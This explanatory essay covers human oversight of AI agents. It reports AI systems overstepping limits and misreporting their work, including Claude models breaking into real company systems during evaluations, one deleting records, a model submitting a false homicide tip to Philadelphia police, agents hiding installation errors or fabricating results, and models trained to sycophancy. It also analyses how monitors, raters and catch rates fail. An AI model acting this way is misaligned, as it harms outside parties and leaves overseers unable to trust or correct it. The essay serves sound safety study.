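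Anthropic's September assessment of the break-ins shows how hard it is to search so many records. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to a Claude model for review. A person reading those at one minute each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so people can do little of this checking.

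### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there, although it had none.

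Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The site had never forwarded it to them.

| Point in time | Who could have intervened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The people who set up the task | They let the model act on pages picked at random |
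| 18 July, before submission | Someone approving each form | Nobody at Anthropic knew about the form |
| On arrival | Whoever or whatever screens the site's tips | The tip ended up marked as spam |
| The next two months | Anyone reading the transcript | Nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip |
| 7 October | The police | They confirmed that the tip had gone no further |

TechCrunch's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after it was sent. If so, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew, and the company informed the police within about three weeks of finding out. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", The Business Times reported in October. They also reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families,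 and said companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Only the website's own screening, which Anthropic had no part in, stopped the tip. Fortune doesn't say whether a person or a program marked it as spam. A more convincing tip might have reached a detective, and stricter screening could block tips from real witnesses.

### A missed error and a missing check

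In the permission-prompt experiment, most testers were shown a dangerous command and approved it. A more careful person or a clearer prompt might have prevented this. In Philadelphia, a more careful reviewer would have made no difference, because nobody saw the form before the model sent it.

The catch rate c, as an employer would normally measure it, covers only actions that people see. Let r be the share of harmful actions that reach the observer in time. The share of all harmful actions that the check stops, or the effective catch rate, is then

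r × c

If 80% of harmful actions reach an observer who catches 90% of those, the observer catches 72% of all harmful actions (0.8 × 0.9). Out of 1,000 harmful actions, 200 never reach the observer and the observer misses another 80, so 280 take effect. A perfect observer would reduce this to 200. Sending every action to the existing observer would reduce it to 100, provided the extra work didn't make the observer less careful.

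A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. If those sessions contain a quarter of the dangerous commands, r is at most 0.75, which lowers the testers' catch rate from 13.6% to an effective rate of about 10%.

An organisation can easily overlook a low r. Planting known errors among the items its reviewers see measures c but not r. In the example, the reviewers would score 90% on such a test, while the check as a whole stopped 72%. To estimate r, somebody has to search a record of everything the system did, including actions nobody reviewed, and that search can also be incomplete, as Anthropic's first scan was.

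### Barriers and the disposition to stop

An action can reach a person because a technical barrier holds it there, as GitHub holds a pull request until a maintainer merges it. It can also reach a person because the model decides to stop and ask. Let b be the share of harmful actions that a barrier sends to a person, and d the share of the rest about which the model asks of its own accord. Then

r = b + (1 − b) × d

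With b = 0.5 and d = 0.6, r is 0.8, as in the example above. If a new version of the model asks about only 20% of the actions that no barrier covers, r falls to 0.6 and the effective catch rate falls from 72% to 54%, even though the reviewers are as good as before. If barriers covered 90% of harmful actions, the same change in the model would lower r only from 0.96 to 0.92.

Good barriers therefore make a check less dependent on training, but persistence weakens the barriers too. If barriers cover 90% of harmful actions and a model finds a way around a third of them, b drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The model is unlikely to ask permission for an action when it has just worked around the barrier to it, so r can't be higher than 0.7 even if the model asks about everything else.

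The model also has to recognise when to ask a person before acting. The police form was open to the public, and nothing in Fortune's account suggests that the model had to get around a restriction to submit it. A model trained to respect every access control might still have sent the tip if it saw the form as an example task. Fortune mentions a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. If a person was supposed to review those forms first, that check depended entirely on the model stopping.

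### What the September assessment found

The four break-ins are the best evidence on how Claude models behave when a barrier fails. In each test, the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human input between the model's actions. Someone checking every few hours would have had several chances to stop each run.

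Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless, meaning willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

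Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in these four cases, which don't include the agent that tried to deceive the open-source maintainer. This is reassuring for anyone who searches transcripts afterwards, since hidden actions would be harder to find. But it didn't protect the organisations under attack, because nobody was reading the transcripts at the time.

The models differed in what made them stop. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as within the scope of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised it. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but it continued in most replays, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.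 A model that is willing to stop still needs a way to abort its task, and preferably a person who will respond to it.

Training can change this behaviour greatly from one model to the next. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic also admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. A company that relies on a model to stop and ask may therefore not know whether it will do so when the company starts using it.

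### What Anthropic changed

In October, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. The UK AI Security Institute also no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

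Cutting the connection protects outside websites better than any reviewer could, as long as the connection is really off. In the four break-ins, it was already supposed to be off. The suspension also halts some evaluations that use live websites to grade Claude on real-world tasks. While they are suspended, Anthropic will learn less about how its models treat real websites, even though customers are already giving agents access to browsers and forms.

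The monitoring partly addresses the danger that someone wrongly believes an internet connection is off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person learns only of actions the classifier flags, so r here is the classifier's catch rate.

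Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report. Blocking them is a sensible minimum, but the company already knew about those cases, and outsiders can't work out even a lower limit for the catch rate without knowing how many there were. In September, Anthropic also tested existing safeguards on the three break-ins it had studied in depth. Claude Code's auto mode classifier would have blocked two of them.

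### Minimal impact and the critics

Anthropic judges that the October cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins. This seems fair for the cases it describes. No detective followed up the false tip, and the company reports nothing comparable to the Opus 4.7 incident, in which the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. But the review is unfinished, so the judgement covers only the cases found so far. It also leaves out the harm that could have happened. The tip did little harm because it ended up as spam, and Anthropic can't count on other websites to screen out its models' mistakes.

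Outside critics focused on the delay and the lack of independent evidence. In *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, Landymore (2026) stressed that the police had heard nothing for months. Rijo objected that Anthropic had made the product, investigated the cases and written them up itself, and that no one independent had verified the cases or their consequences.

Some coverage of the earlier break-ins blamed the models less than Anthropic did. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blamed the test setup: "The environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it." This is close to the explanation Anthropic had withdrawn. The setup was at fault, since Anthropic believes that none of the break-ins would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. But Opus 4.7 had also recognised that its target was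 a real company and attacked it anyway.

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR has already questioned the company's monitoring in a separate review of its risk report. With this access, METR could also count the runs in which Claude could reach real websites and those in which it did something there that nobody had approved. The October report includes neither number.

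## A software installer judged only by its log

People also check AI systems during training, when they rate sample outputs. If a rater misses a fault in an output, training pushes the system towards producing more outputs like it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when the rater sees only part of what an AI did, a condition called partial observability. In its main example, an agent installs software and a person rates it from a log that may omit errors. The rater is competent and knows what outcome they want, so whatever goes wrong comes from what the log leaves out.

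### The robot hand and the diamond

The problem appeared early in RLHF. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp objects, using people's comparisons of video clips. It learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

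Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what to do when no such fix is available. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond, while people judge its plans by what a camera is predicted to show. A plan that protects the diamond and a plan that tampers with the camera can produce the same picture. But an AI that correctly predicts the picture after tampering must in some sense know about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the AI to report such facts.

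### True and apparent return

In the model of Lang and colleagues, an agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Each run of the policy produces a sequence of events s. The true return G(s) is the total value of those events to the rater. The rater doesn't see s, only an observation O(s), which here is the log. From the log, the rater forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that each possible sequence s′ is what happened. The return that the rater believes the agent achieved is the average over these possibilities:

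G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The rater compares runs in pairs and usually prefers the one that looks better, more reliably so when the gap is large:

P(rater prefers s to t) = σ(β × (G_obs(s) − G_obs(t)))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β measures how consistent the rater is.

If the rater sees everything, G_obs equals G. With unlimited comparisons, a training algorithm can reverse the formula and recover the difference in true return between any two runs. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that this determines G up to a constant. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best, so under these ideal conditions the rater's comparisons are enough to identify the best policy.

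If the rater sees only a log, the same calculation recovers G_obs. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it treats G_obs as the true return, G. It therefore favours the policy with the highest average G_obs (J_obs), although the rater wants the one with the highest average G (J).

### Hiding a failed installation

The agent has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, software for running calculations on the card. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can add an instruction to the CUDA command that discards error messages, so that a failure does not appear in the log. The rater dislikes this, and a hidden failure subtracts a further k.

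When a log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let h be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure.

| What happened | What the log shows | G | G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −4 − k | 1 − h(5 + k) |
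| Agent stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | 1 − h(5 + k) |

If CUDA is worth attempting, the agent's choice is between logging errors and hiding them. The two policies look the same when the installation succeeds, so only failures matter. Hiding looks better when 1 − h(5 + k) is greater than −4, which means

h < 5/(5 + k)

In their experiments, Lang and colleagues set k to 1, which puts the threshold at 5/6, or about 83%. A rater who thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure would still reward hiding it. Because the agent may have harmlessly stopped early, this rater estimates the return at −2, which is better than the −4 for a failure the agent reports honestly. If half of all attempts succeed, the honest policy's true and apparent average returns are both 3.5. The policy that hides errors has a true average of 3.0 but an apparent average of 4.5, so RLHF selects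 it.

The threshold falls as the rater's dislike of hidden failures grows. If k were 20, a suspicion of just over 20% would make honesty the better choice.

But a rater's suspicion can also make training teach the wrong policy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, since trying CUDA with errors logged averages −2.5. A rater who is 90% sure that a missing CUDA message means a hidden failure will value stopping at −4.4, so RLHF teaches the agent to try CUDA with errors logged, even though the installation will probably fail. When the chance of success is below one third but above zero, no level of suspicion leads to the right policy, because stopping always produces a log with no CUDA message, while trying CUDA and hiding any error does so only some of the time.

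Lang and colleagues also simulated this example and trained agents in it with an artificial rater. The agents switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test how real people form beliefs about a log.

### Paying for a detailed log

In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, NumPy appears in the log only if its installation fails. A "verbose" setting also records success, but produces a long log that the rater would rather not read. Compared with installing Python alone, successfully installing NumPy adds 5 with the default log and 4 with the long one, while a failed installation subtracts 1.

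This time a silent log could mean that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Let t be the rater's trust, the probability they give to a quiet success. If half of the attempts succeed, the three policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True average | Apparent average, t = 0.1 | Apparent average, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
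| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The quiet installation is best, but RLHF doesn't select it at any level of trust t, because its log looks the same as stopping after Python when it succeeds and worse when it fails. If t is below 0.3, RLHF selects the long log, because the agent gains more from proving its success than it loses by annoying the rater. Above 0.3, RLHF selects stopping after Python, because the rater gives the agent credit for work it didn't do.

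### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each run. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. An error is zero if there is no excess. They average each error over the runs a policy produces and compare these averages with those of the truly best policy.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the best policy's. Hiding CUDA errors fits this definition. At 50% suspicion and even odds of success, the rater overestimates the agent by 1.5 on average, compared with zero for the honest policy.

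A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true average J are both lower than the best policy's. Installing NumPy with the long log is an example. Giving the rater accurate information is normally good, but here the drawbacks outweigh the benefit. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

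The formal definition of overjustification is broader than this comparison suggests. Stopping after Python reveals nothing, but when the rater is trusting it still counts as both failures, because it also avoids the quiet successes that the rater would have underrated.

The main theorem says that when RLHF goes wrong in this setting, at least one of the two failures must occur. It assumes that:

- the same events always produce the same log
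- the rater compares runs by G_obs, as in the formula above
- the algorithm has unlimited comparisons and wrongly assumes that the rater sees everything
- training finds a policy with the highest possible J_obs.

If the learned policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not also have the highest J_obs, the learned policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For every run, G_obs − G equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, since at most one of them is above zero. Averaging over runs gives

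J_obs − J = average overestimation − average underestimation

Moving from the truly best policy to the learned one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. Higher overestimation together with higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with lower J is called overjustification.

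The gap between appearance and reality can widen only in the two ways defined, so the theorem classifies failures but doesn't predict how often they happen or how serious they are. If the log shows everything the rater cares about, RLHF may well find the best policy.

The result matters to anyone who measures human checks. In a blog post also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang considers answers that are simply right or wrong and a rater who is always certain. Overestimation then means approving a wrong answer, and underestimation means rejecting a right one. If training changes the policy but not the share of right answers, then the rater's catch rate (the share of wrong answers rejected), false alarm rate (the share of right answers rejected), or both should fall. A catch rate measured before training may therefore be too high for the trained model.

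### Deception without intent

The derivation doesn't require the agent to want to deceive anyone. RLHF rewards whatever looks good in the log, and discarding error messages makes the log look better. Lang and colleagues define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and Lang writes in a post that the AI may have no wish to create them. Programmers often discard error messages for harmless reasons, and an agent could learn to do it without knowing that a rater exists, so someone who searched its reasoning for a plan to deceive might find nothing.

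Recent agents do misreport failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 widely used agents simple reading, writing and searching tasks in environments where something didn't work. All of them misreported what happened, for example by withholding a failure or claiming to have done something they hadn't.

But such reports don't show that the mechanism in the model is responsible. Unlike the installer, real agents may not have full information about what happened. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools failed made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. When it did, agents reported the failure honestly, and one extra sentence in the instructions cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. Many false reports may therefore come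 from agents guessing because they weren't told that a tool had failed, which developers can fix without changing how raters work. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on human approval also teaches language models to mislead.

The model is also too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps the rater's beliefs fixed while the agent learns. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. A rater who knew that this agent hid every CUDA error and never stopped early would know that a missing CUDA message meant failure, and would penalise it. Real raters may learn some of this as they go. The model is too optimistic in leaving out agents that describe their own work to the rater, since they have many more ways to create a false impression than deleting a line from a log.

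### Modelling what the rater believes

If the algorithm knew how the rater interprets each log, it could stop treating G_obs as the true return. Lang and Forré (2025) illustrate this with the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If a rater praises the robot because they believe it has grasped the ball, the algorithm should reward grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

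Lang and colleagues tried this on four settings of the two installation examples, giving the algorithm the artificial rater's exact beliefs. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, and the corrected version chose the best policy in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because in the CUDA example even a perfect model of the rater leaves the true return uncertain.

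They call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of every change to the returns that some set of rewards could produce and that leaves the rater's expected return for each possible log the same, so no number of comparisons can reveal it. In symbols, the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ converts rewards into returns and B converts returns into the rater's expectations.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has arranged to discard errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the comparisons reveal only their average value, which is 10. Each is in fact worth 10, but the comparisons would be the same if success were worth 110 with errors discarded and −90 without. An algorithm that learned the second set of values would train the agent to discard errors every time. The NumPy example doesn't have this ambiguity,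 because the other logs provide enough information to work out the values that the silent log does not determine.

When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But those beliefs are hard to specify even approximately, because the method needs the probability that the rater assigns to each possible sequence of events given each possible log, and people don't think about complex tasks that way.

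Lang and Forré therefore replace whole sequences with features, such as whether an installation worked. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, taken across all observations, vary enough to span every combination of features that can occur. Their version also covers a rater who sees everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a mathematical proof too hard for them. The algorithm no longer needs the rater's exact features, only a model flexible enough to represent them. Lang and Forré suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this in practice.

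### Showing the rater more

The simplest remedy for the installer is to include the commands in the log. The rater could then see the instruction to discard errors, so a hidden failure would score −4 − k, and hiding it would no longer raise the installer's score. OpenAI used the same kind of fix when it added white lines to the robot's scene.

Giving the rater more information works when the designers know what is missing. Christiano and colleagues recommended adding more cameras around the diamond as a precaution, but they didn't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools all the cameras, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. More information also takes longer to read. Lang and colleagues expect real logs to run to thousands of lines, and a rater who skims them again sees only part of what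 happened.

More careful rating may not help if the rater still lacks the missing information. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best action and a worse one usually lead to outcomes that look identical, but the best action occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If the rater prefers the look that the two actions share, training selects the worse action, because it produces that look every time. If the rater prefers the third outcome, training selects another action that always leads to it. No preferences the rater could have would make training select the best action.

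The person rating the installer could also run a program that needs CUDA before giving a score. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this delayed rating with chatbots that advised shoppers, using another AI model as the shopper during training. When the simulated shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When the shopper saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and real value rose together. In a separate study, people also got better results from the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes. The method can't help with a failure that doesn't show up in the outcomes the rater sees.

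### Asking the AI, or another AI

A rater who can't see what happened might ask the agent. Christiano and colleagues explain why its answers could be unreliable. Suppose developers train an AI to answer questions about the diamond, using cases in which people know the right answer. This could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the AI knows, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the camera. If people never make mistakes in training, both give the same answers there. They differ only when the camera is wrong, which is when the answer matters. If people do make mistakes in training, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

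*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves formal versions of this argument. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an AI can learn, every agent that meets the paper's definition of robustly capable will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, but it doesn't have to.

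Attempts to favour the honest version have also had problems. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward answers that vary more. The reasoning is that a human simulator's answers vary less, because it says the diamond is safe whenever the picture looks fine. But a dishonest AI could vary its answers by picking at random among the situations that fit the picture.

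Developers can instead give the full record to a second AI. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that modelling a rater's beliefs in advance doesn't suit open-ended tasks. They train a monitor that reads everything the agent did and earns a reward for each deception it correctly exposes. A fixed verifier decides whether each accusation is supported, and the agent receives a penalty for each one that is. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the agent's only stable strategy if the penalty is large enough and the verifier's error, if any, is less than half the monitor's reward for a correct accusation.

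They tested this on three small language models. In one task, the agents answered questions by searching and had access to a forbidden source of correct answers. Before training, they used the source less than 1% of the time. After ordinary training that rewarded correct answers, they used it at least 99.7% of the time, and in 5% to 15% of cases they presented the result as a normal search. With the trained monitor, the agents stopped using the source and answered 38% to 47% of the questions correctly without it. Ordinary training had less consistent effects elsewhere. In a role-playing task about admitting mistakes, ordinary training lowered the deception rate for two of the three models.

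The result depends heavily on the verifier. When Li and colleagues removed the step that checks whether the monitor's quotations appear in the record, the verifier's estimated error exceeded the limit and the agents went back to using the forbidden source 99.9% of the time. With the full verifier, the estimates stayed below the limit for all three models, though one was 0.485 against a limit of 0.5. Those estimates come from average rates of wrong verdicts, but the theorem requires a limit on the verifier's worst-case error. An agent that found a kind of deception the verifier always rejected as unproven could keep using it, even if the verifier's average error was low.

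## Whether training on human approval teaches models to mislead

The installer that hid its errors was a mathematical example with an artificial rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a similar effect with real language models and human raters. People accepted more of the models' wrong answers after RLHF than before it. Other researchers later found serious faults in how the experiment trained its models, so the result is disputed. Outside the laboratory, the clearest case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users.

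### How ratings change a model

Before RLHF, developers train a model to predict text and then to imitate good example answers. RLHF adds three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. The developers collect many such choices.
2. They train a reward model to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people choose. In the usual version, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the same function as in the installer example.
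3. They adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of the third step:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. The reward model learns what people choose and has no separate information about what is true. Random errors by raters tend to average out, but a bias that many raters share becomes part of the score, and the third step then trains the language model towards that bias.

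Even a mild bias among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.41 higher (the logarithm of 60/40), and training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^β, where β is how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the trained model agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. This kind of training amplifies a habit the model already has, so a model that starts out agreeing only once in a thousand times would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

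Occasional strong disapproval can reverse the effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant. Agreement then scores slightly lower on average than correction, because the reward model fits a 99% rejection rate with a very large score gap.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write many answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user's mistake rose on those questions and fell on the others.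 The same reward model can therefore make a language model more honest on most questions and less honest on a large minority.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues asked whether a model trained in this way also misleads the people who judge it. They distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and the automatic score used in training. Training can raise the automatic score without improving correctness. If people have the same weaknesses as the automatic score, their approval will rise too.

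The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They trained it once with a task-specific reward model, based on people's judgements of such arguments, and once with a general one, based on the preferences of chatbot users. In the second task, a model wrote short programs.

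The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers the model gave before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

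| Training | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved.

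The last column matters most for safety. The overall error rate combines two mistakes, rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 answers, 50 of them wrong, and each misjudge 20. No wrong answers get through if all of the first reviewer's mistakes are rejections, but 20 get through if all of the second reviewer's mistakes are acceptances. The overall error rate can also change because the model gives a different mix of right and wrong answers. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem in the last column by using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

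The share of wrong answers that reviewers caught therefore fell from 59% to 35% and from 53% to 30% in the two reading settings, and from 70% to 52% in programming. Testing the reviewers on the original model would have overestimated their catch rate on the trained model by about 20 percentage points.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the programmers wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

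### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran this work's code as a first step toward building on it. At first they got the same pattern in the reading task, with the automatic score rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

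During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward model never saw the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it couldn't check a quotation or reward a correct answer for being correct. Because the model usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

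The critics then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering. With these changes, training on the automatic score raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further run, the critics kept the newer model and the new instructions but no longer had the full stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, which shows how much the stories mattered, but the original pattern of a rising score and falling accuracy didn't return. The older model or the original instructions must therefore have contributed to that pattern, although Chandna and colleagues' summary attributes it entirely to the missing information. Their definition also requires accuracy to fall, so it would not count a model that grew more persuasive while its accuracy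 stayed at chance.

The critique retested only one of the three settings, reading with the general reward model, because each run needed eight powerful processors for about three days. It also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would accept a larger share of the improved model's wrong answers. Even if acceptance of wrong answers rose from 47% to 70%, as in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%, because the model would make fewer mistakes.

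The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that people found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues think these faults could explain part of the effect, but would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of it.

That result has a different weakness, which Wen and colleagues disclosed. The programming model was trained without human ratings. Instead, the researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests. This rule agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The experiment therefore shows that a model trained to pass a shallow check can learn to pass similar checks by people, which is close to the original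 claim but not the same.

### The reply and the common ground

Wen and colleagues answered that the reward models' flaws were deliberate, meant to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. They said they did not tell the model to deceive or explicitly reward deception. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still say the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

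The point about time is reasonable, since few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes. But the people in the study could at least look up a quotation in the passage, which the reward model could not do. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that judges in the earlier research it followed had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Readers of the paper would have assumed the training was ordinary.

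The reading experiment is best understood as an extreme case of a rater who doesn't see what matters, which is the condition the installer example describes mathematically. It shows little about how much a carefully run RLHF process misleads people. Neither side disputes that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The critics consider this clearly true and say it has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

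### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

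The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update also liked it. However, some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

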